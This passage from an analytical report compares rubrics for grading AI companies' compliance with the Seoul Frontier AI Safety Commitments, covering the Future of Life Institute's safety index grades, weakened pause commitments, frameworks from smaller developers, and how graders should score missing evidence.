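| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F (0.33) | Not graded |

The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited it for naming an officer responsible for the policy and for planning outside reviews. Their main complaint about the others was that nobody independent can stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, Google DeepMind does not make clear who decides, and Meta's framework gives its board no specific power over deployment.

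They also complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative. Several companies put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's figures for a catastrophic event are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. But the reviewers wanted companies to specify the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI has numerical thresholds of this kind for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control. It still got a D, because its framework doesn't connect the thresholds to particular safeguards or name anyone to make the decision. The grade is for the August 2025 framework, because xAI's current one took effect after the cutoff for evidence.

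Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, although the scale would suggest an F for companies with no framework. The institute explains that reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers also gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

Anyone checking compliance with the Seoul pledge would separate Z.ai from Alibaba, because Z.ai promised a framework and has not published one, while Alibaba never promised one. This difference is easy to miss in the sheet, which puts the Seoul text only in Mistral's column. Z.ai shares a column with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which uses the text of Chinese industry commitments that all three have signed.

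### How the weakened promises to pause affected the grades

The finding that drew most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute's staff had traced the wording through successive versions of each framework:

- **Anthropic** dropped its 2023 commitment to pause in February 2026, in the change discussed earlier.
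- **OpenAI** originally ruled out deploying any model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards. Its April 2025 framework requires a halt to development only at the highest capability level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.
- **Google DeepMind** wrote in its first version that it "would" put deployment or development on hold. In the second version its plan "may involve" doing so, and the two latest versions contain no such commitment.
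- **Meta** replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations" in April 2026. At the next threshold down, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

These changes happened at different times. OpenAI made its change eight months before METR counted the company's framework among those with conditions for halting, but METR checked only whether such conditions existed, not how much they would bind the company.

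The index has no rule for deducting points when a company weakens a promise. The evidence on pausing is in the sheet for Existential Safety, but the published criticism on that subject appears mostly under Safety Frameworks. All the reviewers received every sheet, so any of them could have lowered a company's grade in either domain, both or neither. According to its summary page, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much, if at all, weaker promises on pausing lowered each company's grades.

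The companies' changes to their promises to stop probably had little effect on their overall grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework. Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+ in the edition after it removed its only firm promise to stop. Of the four companies, only OpenAI has a lower overall letter grade than in Winter 2025, and it had changed its promise well before that edition. All four have very low Existential Safety grades, but the reviewers had many other reasons, above all that no company has a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems.

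There is a case for grading this way. The institute asks reviewers to apply absolute standards, and a detailed framework with a weak promise to pause could well be safer than a vague one with a strong promise. But this approach means Anthropic's B- isn't evidence that the company kept the halt commitment. The institute's recommendations are also uneven. It asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat, but its lists for OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing.

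Some of the companies now express support for a pause, but with a condition that the Seoul promise did not have. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support it. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would do so only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms, and that none has offered to go first.

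### Comparing one edition with another

The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that people can follow each company over time, and arrows on its scorecard show whose grade has risen or fallen. But the index has grown from six companies in the 2024 edition to seven in the Summer 2025 edition (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*) and nine now. The panel has also changed, most recently when Robert Trager of Oxford University joined it.

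The 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two under Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their models. A company's grade in that domain could therefore fall because the panel had a new question to consider. Reviewers also choose their own weights, so they can apply an indicator unevenly, as they did with military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work, but the institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

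Safety Frameworks grades are easier to compare between the last two editions because the domain's indicators did not change. But a new reviewer can still change a grade. If four people grade a domain, and a reviewer who would give a company a B replaces one who would give it a C, the company's average rises by 0.25, nearly a full step on the scale, even though the company has done nothing differently.

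Rankings are even less stable. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but both had a D in Winter 2025, so little separated them to begin with. A one-step difference in grade between two editions is weak evidence of change. A move of a full letter, or a trend over several editions, would be stronger evidence.

### The panel's outlook and size

Axios observed that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of them, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, sharply criticised the companies in statements the institute published with the results. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

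The institute responds that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it concedes that "Panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments". Experts who worry about catastrophic risk may still be right about which company handles it best, and qualified people with no view on the subject would be hard to find. Still, a panel that included some experts who worry less would be more persuasive, particularly if its members broadly agreed on the ranking.

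The institute's outlook also affects what the panel grades. Existential Safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Without this domain, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, and the order of the top four would stay the same. So the outlook probably affects how harsh the grades are more than which company comes first.

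Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing are harder to defend. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Reviewers may give these little weight, but a company could run an excellent safety programme and still disagree with the statement.

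Another problem is that the panel has only seven reviewers, and fewer may grade any given domain. The institute accepts that such a panel cannot cover every relevant field, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes their grades less consistent. It tries to make them more consistent by giving every reviewer the same evidence and the same description of each letter grade. Outsiders cannot check how well this works, because the institute does not publish individual grades or the number of reviewers in each domain. An average of C might mean that every reviewer chose a C, or that half chose a B and half a D. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could report how often their two graders agreed. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming reviewers.

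Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, since its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit. One indicator, for example, covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral promised one in Seoul.

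### Chinese companies and self-governance

Three of the nine companies are Chinese, and none scored above a D- overall. An obvious objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing voluntary policies on how they will govern themselves, as American companies often do. Chinese companies more often take direction from laws, official standards and drafts of future rules, so a company that follows its government's instructions carefully may have little of its own to publish.

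The institute suggests that voluntary commitments may be scarce in China partly because regulatory expectations differ there, and says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to honour their own promises or rules that have not yet taken effect. Its grading sheets therefore summarise the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. Reviewers could read, for instance, that penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and that companies widely follow standards that are officially voluntary. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

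The summaries help only where rules exist. According to the institute, no binding national regulation in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or requires companies to assess them. A Chinese company could therefore obey every binding rule without having a threshold for biological weapons. A voluntary national standard on risk management covers some frontier risks, including weapons development and loss of control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons and self-replication, but its detailed testing requirements focus on cyberattacks.

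The grades fit both explanations. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best in Current Harms, where each got a C-, well ahead of Meta's D-. That domain relies most on test results and least on published policies. Both companies got an F in Risk Assessment, which depends on what companies publish about their own testing. This pattern could appear if the index undervalued companies that do safety work without writing about it, or if Chinese regulation had made the companies careful about everyday harms but mostly had not addressed catastrophic risks.

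The reviewers leaned toward the second explanation. They called leaving the whole question to government guidance "complete passivity" for a company building very advanced AI. The institute recommends that all three companies publish a full framework. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, this is advice about good practice, but Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one, so differences in national custom are a much weaker excuse for its missing framework.

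## Grading companies that have no frontier model

Grading all twenty Seoul signatories, and not just the seven in the AI Safety Index, means grading IBM, Samsung, Naver, G42, Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute, which build AI models but not the most advanced ones. The commitments are ambiguous about whether such companies had to publish a safety framework. The share of signatories that kept the promise to publish ranges from 60% to 100%, depending on how a grader resolves this ambiguity.

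### An exemption or a deadline

The ambiguity comes from a definitions note at the end of the text. In AGORA's copy, references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", and a frontier model must match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

One can read this note as exempting a company from the commitments until it builds a frontier model. Under the preamble, companies are to demonstrate that they have developed "their frontier AI models" responsibly, and a company with no such models has nothing to demonstrate. It also has no model to assess under paragraph I or to halt under paragraph IV.

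One can also read the promise to publish as a deadline for every signatory, whatever it builds. The note limits which *models* the commitments cover, but the promise binds "the above organisations", which the text lists by name, and sets a fixed date with no condition.

The deadline reading fits the rest of the text better, because companies need a plan before they have a frontier model. Paragraph I requires them to assess a model before deploying it, and paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds". A company that writes its thresholds only after it has a frontier model will have developed that model without them.

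The exemption also leads to odd results if a grader applies the definition literally. Only a few companies can match the most advanced models at any time, and the list changes with each major release. A company could owe a framework in March and be exempt in June because a competitor had released a better model. Most of the original sixteen companies would have signed a promise that did not apply to them, which they and the two governments probably did not intend.

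But the exemption makes sense for conduct, since Naver has no frontier model to test. A grader can therefore hold every signatory to the publishing deadline and mark the testing and halting items "not applicable" for companies below the frontier. Pledges written for particular kinds of company, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would have avoided the problem.

### Published or not

The simplest test is whether a company has published a framework, which takes far less judgement to decide than a grade. The usual source is METR's register of published policies, though METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

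In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues assess twelve frameworks and name six signatories without one, which accounts for eighteen of the twenty signatories. The other two are IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR lists separately.

METR's count dates from December 2025. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from two of the six companies, Mistral and Z.ai. It does not cover the other four, so the total could have risen slightly since METR's count.

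Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have given the EU's AI Office a framework that the public cannot see. That would help European regulators, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

### Six ways to count

To calculate compliance under the exemption, a grader needs a list of frontier developers. The table below uses the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral. This list is a rough proxy because the index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft. The framework counts come from METR.

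| Treatment of companies with no frontier model | Signatories counted | Kept the promise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They owed a framework like everyone else, and get an F without one | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| They meet a lighter standard by publishing any account of how they govern AI | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| "Not applicable", whether or not they published | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| "Not applicable", but only if they published nothing | 14 | 12 | 86% |
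| Full marks by default | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| The grader removes every company without a framework from the sample | 12 | 12 | 100% |

The companies' conduct is the same in every row. Adding Amazon and Microsoft to the frontier developers would raise the share from 71% to 78%, because both have published frameworks.

The Midas Project seems to have graded the most strictly, with six F grades. Wang and colleagues handled a similar problem the most generously, giving Palantir full marks for protecting the weights of frontier models it did not have.

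The 86% comes from the easy mistake of excusing IBM for having no frontier model but still counting Naver's framework as a success. This uses the exemption only to remove failures. If IBM is exempt, Naver is too, and neither should affect the total.

Stelling and colleagues excluded the eight signatories that had no framework. This is reasonable in a study of what frameworks contain, but the results are weak evidence about the signatories as a group. If those eight had each scored zero, the average score would have been two fifths lower.

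Removing these companies also creates a bad incentive. Cohere published a framework and came last in the study with 8%, while IBM, which published less about severe risks, does not appear in the ranking. A company that cared only about its reputation might conclude that publishing nothing is better than publishing something weak. A grader can fix this by listing the missing companies below the ranked ones, with "no framework" in place of a score.

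### Small developers that published

The start-up Magic shows that a company can write a useful framework before it has a frontier model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Magic's policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and operate on their own, and help with biological weapons. Its capability levels are only "illustrative", but Magic commits to developing detailed tests for all four dangers before it deploys frontier coding models. Magic has thus postponed the expensive work until it is needed and told the public in advance what will trigger it.

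METR found seven of its nine common elements in Magic's policy but only five in Naver's framework, which lacks capability thresholds and security measures for model weights.

METR found all nine elements in G42's framework, as it did for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It found eight in Amazon's and six in xAI's. The count is a crude measure, but it suggests that a company without a frontier model can still include the expected elements in its framework.

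However, SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by SaferAI's founder. Other small developers could ask for similar help, and METR also offers support with writing these policies. But SaferAI is also one of the graders, and G42's framework is among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. An organisation that helps write a framework should leave the scoring to someone else, or at least state its role next to the score.

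### Cohere's different list of risks

METR counts Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* as published, so Cohere met the simplest test. But the preamble specifies a framework "focused on severe risks", and Cohere's is mostly about other things. It covers misuse such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR's summary of its coverage does not include biological weapons or loss of human control, which most other frameworks cover in some form.

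A company that sells less capable models to businesses has good reason to worry about insecure code. Cohere's customers are more likely to suffer from it than from a pandemic that someone designed using Cohere's models. The child-safety risks are also severe by any ordinary standard. But Cohere's framework lacks thresholds and halting conditions, the main parts of paragraphs II and IV, so it doesn't specify what Cohere should do if a future model turns out to be dangerous.

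How well Cohere did therefore depends on whether it was exempt. If it was, it published a framework without having to. If the deadline applied, it published on time but left out much of the promised content. "Published, incomplete" is a fairer description than an F, which would group Cohere with Inflection AI, or a pass, which would group it with G42.

The difference METR draws between a framework and a general governance document also looks small in Cohere's case. Cohere's framework has four of the nine elements: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, accountability, and a policy on updates. A sympathetic reader could find something close to the last three in what IBM published.

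### IBM: open about its models, with no plan for severe risks

IBM's results seem contradictory. The secondhand table of The Midas Project's verdicts lists IBM among the companies that did not fulfil the Seoul pledge, but IBM came first that same year in a ranking of AI companies' transparency.

IBM's response to the pledge supports the verdict in the table. *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), which IBM published three days before the Paris summit, acknowledges that the company signed in Seoul and explains how its existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It describes IBM's ethics principles, its data management and a guide to the responsible use of Granite, IBM's family of models. The guide's four steps are preparing data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening for vulnerabilities, and improving it in response to feedback. The response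 includes no risk thresholds and no conditions under which IBM would stop developing or deploying a model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while the average was about 41. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did.

These results are compatible because the index and the pledge cover different things. About a third of the index's indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data sources, computing power and energy use. Others cover the model itself, how it reaches users and its effects on society. IBM can answer such questions in great detail without having decided what it would do if a model could help someone build a weapon.

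xAI has the reverse combination. It tied for last place in the index with 14 points, yet it has a published safety framework with numerical thresholds. Neither company's transparency score would have helped a grader to guess whether it had a framework.

Effort and business model also affect index scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports, as IBM did. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know where a model's training data came from. IBM's response to the Seoul pledge also cited an achievement that the pledge did not ask for, Stanford University's recognition of Granite as one of the world's most transparent models. This apparently refers to an earlier edition of the index.

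IBM presented its existing practices as an answer to the pledge, although it could have argued that the note on definitions exempted it. This suggests that it thought it owed an answer. A grader should record that IBM responded on time but published no framework for severe risks. The grader should also note that IBM's models are below the frontier, so the missing framework probably matters less than it would at OpenAI.

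### Samsung's two Seoul pledges

Samsung also joined a second pledge with a similar name. The Korea Times (2024) reported that fourteen companies announced the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" at a side event of the summit and agreed to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit from AI. Eight of them, including Samsung, IBM, Naver and Cohere, were also among the sixteen that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

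Samsung says on its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, that it fulfilled the *business* pledge, partly by announcing its AI Safety Framework around the time of the Paris summit. The page does not mention the frontier commitments, so a grader who counts the framework towards them gives Samsung credit that it does not claim there.

The contents of Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* also fit the business pledge better. The framework is for AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and its red team looks for security weaknesses, which developers fix before a second assessment. These checks are sensible for consumer devices, but the framework includes no threshold for severe risks and no promise to halt.

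### A framework for companies below the frontier

A company like IBM or Samsung could keep the pledge without copying Anthropic's policy. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks template written for this purpose. It has an undemanding set of measures that applies immediately and a stricter set that takes effect if the company's models become too capable.

The company stays on the cheap measures as long as three conditions hold:

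- Its models score below chosen levels on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests setting these levels below the best models of early 2024.
- Its models score well below human experts and leading models on inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- It has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data, since a model can be weak in general but dangerous in one field.

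If any of these fails, the stricter measures take effect. The company has to test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and match its security and safeguards to the results. It tests again at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computing power as the last one it tested. Before training a larger model, it has to argue in writing that the model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party has to approve the argument. The company halts development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

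The template also has blanks for how the company chose its thresholds and for examples of intolerable situations, both of which appear in paragraph II. A small developer that filled it in honestly would satisfy most of the document items in the Seoul pledge. METR describes its example frameworks as illustrations rather than recommendations, and warns in this one that the stricter measures may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models.

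The Seoul definition compares a model with the best current ones, so it never covers a company that always stays a year behind, however dangerous its models become. METR's suggested threshold is fixed at the level of the leading models in early 2024. By December 2026, a developer would have to be more than two and a half years behind the leaders to remain below it. A fixed threshold is more sensible because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

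### Who decides which standard applies

A lighter standard for smaller developers saves money and avoids paperwork about dangers their models cannot yet cause. It also gives these developers less reason to ignore the pledge. The main objection is that companies might choose the lighter standard for themselves and never leave it.

METR's template lets the company choose the test scores that trigger stricter measures. One suggested test, ProtocolQA, asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79% on it, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A company that set its limit at 50% would have to adopt the stricter measures before its model matched GPT-4o, but with a limit of 78% it could keep the less strict measures even if its model outscored o1-preview. METR advises companies to set the limit well below the scores of both the experts and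 the leading models, but nobody enforces this advice.

The template includes some protection. Companies publish their scores with each release and share them with an outside auditor every three to six months. They can raise the limits later, but they have to announce the change. A grader could therefore mark a company down for setting a high limit, or for raising the limit just as its models were about to reach it.

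It would be better still if someone other than the company decided whether it has a frontier model. Before the Seoul summit, CFG, a European think tank, proposed treating any model as high-risk if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer that disclosed how much computing power it used would have little room to dispute whether its model met that threshold. The EU's code of practice also separates companies by their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the code's rules on safety frameworks are for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category that applies whether or not the company considers itself a frontier developer.

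Z.ai shows why computing power may not be enough. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent. In two outside evaluations, it also did about as well as leading American models in cybersecurity. Researchers at Graphistry, which ran one of the evaluations, suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, a company can get close to the frontier with much less computing power than the leaders used, and could stay under CFG's limit.

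Testing the models directly avoids this problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 and compared it with earlier US and Chinese frontier models. A grader could use results like these to assign each company to a standard without the company's agreement. The rubric would state in advance which score moves a company to the full standard, and the grader would check again after each major release.

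Graders should also date any "not applicable" grade. A grader who gave Z.ai that grade in February 2025 because its models were behind the frontier would have had to withdraw it by June 2026 at the latest. By then, Z.ai had released a model close to the frontier without publishing the thresholds it was supposed to define beforehand.

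## What counts as evidence and what silence means

Graders' choice of what to read can reverse a ranking. For their SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that covers many other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while other assessments also reward things like published safety research.

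Graders also have to decide what to do when they find nothing. The table shows how SaferAI's study and the four rubrics described earlier handle both points.

| Rubric | Sources admitted | Sources excluded | Cut-off date | Can companies reply? | Score when graders find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study | The published framework | Model cards, research papers, internal practice | No exact date; before February 2026 | No step described | 0% |
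| White House rubric | Anything the company deliberately published | Leaks, journalism, outside analysis | 31 December 2024 | No step described | 0 |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents, test results, journalism, survey answers | No category ruled out | 3 June 2026 | Yes, through the survey | Each reviewer decides |
| GovAI rubric | Depends on the method; audits add confidential material | No category ruled out | Left to the organiser | In an audit, through interviews | No fixed grade, but a penalty for poor transparency |
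| The Midas Project's tracker | The company's policy, plus evidence of how it carried it out | Not stated | Not stated; first published 10 February 2025 | It invited feedback after publication | Not stated; probably an F if there is no framework |

The dates matter when comparing results. Stelling and colleagues read Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still included a commitment to pause. The AI Safety Index panel graded Anthropic after it dropped that commitment.

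### Why graders read different things

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents. Stelling and colleagues now read only each company's framework, and they give three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a model card or research paper may describe something the company did once. Some companies also publish far more than others, which could favour larger companies. Finally, model cards vary in detail even within one company, so graders can't score them consistently.

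The first reason is persuasive if the goal is to learn what a company has promised. But the rule favors companies that write good policies, where previously the advantage went to companies that publish a lot. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documentation. They respond that they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly anyway.

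Wang and colleagues also accept research papers and model cards, but only the company's own, so that each company controls its score. But companies rarely publish evidence against themselves. Journalism has the opposite bias, because reporters are more likely to write about a broken promise than a kept one. They also pay more attention to famous companies. A rubric that uses only one of these sources will therefore tend to be too generous or too harsh.

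The Future of Life Institute prefers company documents where they exist, but it also uses investigative journalism, which it credits with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. For instance, reviewers marked Meta down on whistleblowing because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its written policy was reasonable.

The institute's survey lets companies fill gaps. It asks, for example, whether outside evaluators have financial ties to the company whose models they test. The institute publishes the answers in full so readers can see what the panel saw, but it can't verify them and has to assume they are true.

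Alaga and colleagues would go furthest, by letting auditors see confidential material. The auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public would have to take their grades largely on trust.

The Midas Project did not state an evidence rule when it announced its results, but its phrase "publicly fulfill" suggests that private compliance did not count. Excluding private compliance is fair for the framework itself, because the companies promised to publish it.

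### One exercise under five rules

Suppose that Larch, the invented company from the section on GovAI's rubric, has published a research paper about a red-teaming exercise. Before Larch released its flagship model, five outside specialists spent three weeks looking for any dangerous behaviour, including kinds nobody had predicted. Larch's framework does not mention the exercise or promise another. The paper came out before each rubric's cut-off date, and the flagship model is still current.

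- **SaferAI's study:** Larch gets 0% for identifying unknown risks, because the framework doesn't mention open-ended red-teaming.
- **White House rubric:** Larch probably gets 1 for external red-teaming. It gets 0 for internal red-teaming, and 0 for coverage unless the specialists tested every risk area the White House listed. That makes 33% for the red-teaming commitment, the score that Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI received for the same combination.
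- **AI Safety Index:** The exercise has no score of its own. The institute's staff would probably list it under Risk Assessment as external testing before release. It could raise Larch's grade in that domain, but each reviewer decides how much it matters.
- **GovAI rubric:** The paper could help Larch's grade for credibility, as empirical evidence, while the omission from the framework could hurt its grade for transparency. An auditor could also ask staff whether Larch plans to repeat the exercise.
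- **The Midas Project's tracker:** The exercise might improve the letter grade, which takes account of conduct. Its effect on the verdict is unclear.

Stelling and colleagues illustrate their rule with open-ended red-teaming, which Anthropic described in a 2022 paper. They argue that if the practice is missing from the company's current framework, the paper may describe an experiment that Anthropic later abandoned.

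Their score of zero is reasonable, but their definition of zero goes too far. Under it, zero means both that the framework does not mention the practice and that there is "no evidence that the Provider has considered or addressed this aspect". The second part is false for Larch, because the paper is public evidence that it has. Defining zero as "not in the framework" would be more accurate.

### Not done, not disclosed or not found

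A company that scores zero for missing evidence may not follow the practice being graded, may follow it without disclosing it, or may have published evidence that the graders missed, and there may be other explanations. The third is more likely than it sounds. Wang and colleagues read hundreds of documents but do not consider their collection exhaustive, partly because companies retire old pages and place important ones several layers deep in their websites.

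A grader can judge which explanation for a company's silence is most likely by asking whether the company would have had a reason to publish. A company that offers rewards for finding flaws in its models has to advertise the rewards, or nobody will report flaws. If graders find no such scheme, there probably isn't one. But a company with excellent defences against theft has good reason to keep quiet about them, so a grader can infer much less from its silence.

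It also matters whether the company was asked. A company may leave something off its website because nobody thought to include it, but ignoring a direct question is a choice. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, though it had answered in every earlier edition. That is harder to excuse than a gap in a policy document, but it doesn't show that xAI has something to hide.

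Experts with the same evidence disagree about what silence means. When the institute's reviewers graded whistleblower protections, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported there. All three companies got an F for governance and accountability. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there. The governance grade covers more than whistleblower protections, but the absence of reported retaliation evidently did little to offset missing policies.

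Graders can also infer too much from silence. The institute reports that no company conducts human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, for the flagship models it assessed. Unless the companies confirmed this, the evidence shows only that none has disclosed such a trial.

A careless grader can penalise companies for being candid. According to the institute, only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of its external tests related to its own use of its models, saying that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. The advice is sensible, but reviewers had no comparable fact to criticise at companies that disclosed nothing about their timing. A grader should give credit for such a disclosure even when it reveals a bad practice.

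### Information that companies may withhold

Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments lets companies keep some sensitive details from the public, but it doesn't excuse a company that has published no framework, since publishing one was the central promise.

A company can often disclose that a safeguard exists without revealing how it works. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing information with the government because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The public knew about the agreements without seeing what the government learned. Wang and colleagues also recognise that a company may need permission from a government or another company before disclosing what they have shared.

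Graders of the Seoul pledge could use the same approach. A company that relies on paragraph VII would have to state what kind of information it is withholding, why, and which trusted actors have seen it. The grader would then record "withheld, with reasons" instead of a zero. A company that says nothing would not get this mark; otherwise, any company could claim afterwards that its silence was for security.

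The Future of Life Institute does not score how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. This avoids giving companies undeserved zeros, but it also removes a reason to disclose more. A rubric for the Seoul pledge could not easily leave out the security of model weights, since paragraph III specifically mentions it.

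### Should "no evidence" be a separate mark?

Rating systems for climate policy have handled missing evidence in different ways. According to its *About our Scores*, InfluenceMap shows "n/a" for a company's links to industry associations when its researchers have collected little evidence on them. Net Zero Tracker, which assesses climate targets, gives a company a red mark if its target excludes the emissions of its suppliers and customers, and the same mark if the target doesn't specify whether it covers them.

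The second approach suits document items. A framework that doesn't mention a threshold has no threshold, so a zero is correct. The same goes for a climate target that omits important details. For conduct items, "no evidence" should be a separate mark, because a missing document does not show that the company failed to act.

The published reasons for the White House scores make it possible to see what this would do to totals. Wang and colleagues distinguish in their explanations between finding no relevant evidence and finding evidence that fell short, though both score 0. The table separates the two for three companies. (Two of Amazon's six "nothing found" items have slightly different wording.)

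| Company | Passed | Evidence fell short | Nothing found | Published score | Score if "nothing found" items do not count | Score if the company passed all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| Amazon | 20 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Adobe | 11 | 9 | 10 | 37% | 55% | 70% |

Removing the "nothing found" items from the total would be a mistake. It would raise Adobe's score by 18 percentage points and Anthropic's by only 6, because Adobe disclosed less. A company that published one good practice and nothing else would score 100%.

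Keeping the published score and showing the last column beside it would be better. Adobe's result would then be "37%, or up to 70% if it does everything we found no evidence about". The upper figure is very unlikely to be right, but the gap shows how much of the score depends on silence. Adobe could narrow the gap by disclosing more, but its published score would rise only if the new evidence was good enough to pass.

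This also affects how confident we can be in a ranking. Anthropic is 13 points ahead of Amazon on published evidence, but both have the same upper limit. Adobe's upper limit is below Anthropic's published score, so missing evidence alone could not explain why Adobe ranks lower.

### New evidence from Europe and California

Companies now have to produce evidence that did not exist when they signed the Seoul commitments, though the public can see only some of it.

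Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, their safety frameworks and reports on the models that pose systemic risk. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore give the AI Office detailed evidence and still get a zero from a grader who relies on public documents.

California's SB 53 produces more public evidence. It requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, so these redactions are much like items marked "withheld, with reasons". Reports of serious incidents go to the state government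 and are exempt from public-records requests.

These duties make silence more informative. If a company covered by SB 53 releases a new frontier model and graders find no risk summary, the company has probably broken the law or the graders have missed something. A missing summary from a small developer that the law doesn't cover means much less, so graders should record which companies it covers.

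The laws also complicate the rule that graders read only a company's framework, because a company may now have two. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published a second document, its "Frontier Compliance Framework" of December 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's older policy because it was more comprehensive. But if a company makes a promise in only one of its two documents, its score could depend on which one the grader reads.

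## Turning partial compliance into a score

Companies rarely meet or miss an item completely. A framework may define one threshold carefully and another vaguely, and the grader has to turn this into a single score. Graders of AI companies have mainly used yes-or-no scores, three-level verdicts, letter grades and maturity scales, which have several described levels from absent to exemplary. These methods can give very different results for the same framework, even when the graders agree on all the facts.

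### One framework, five totals

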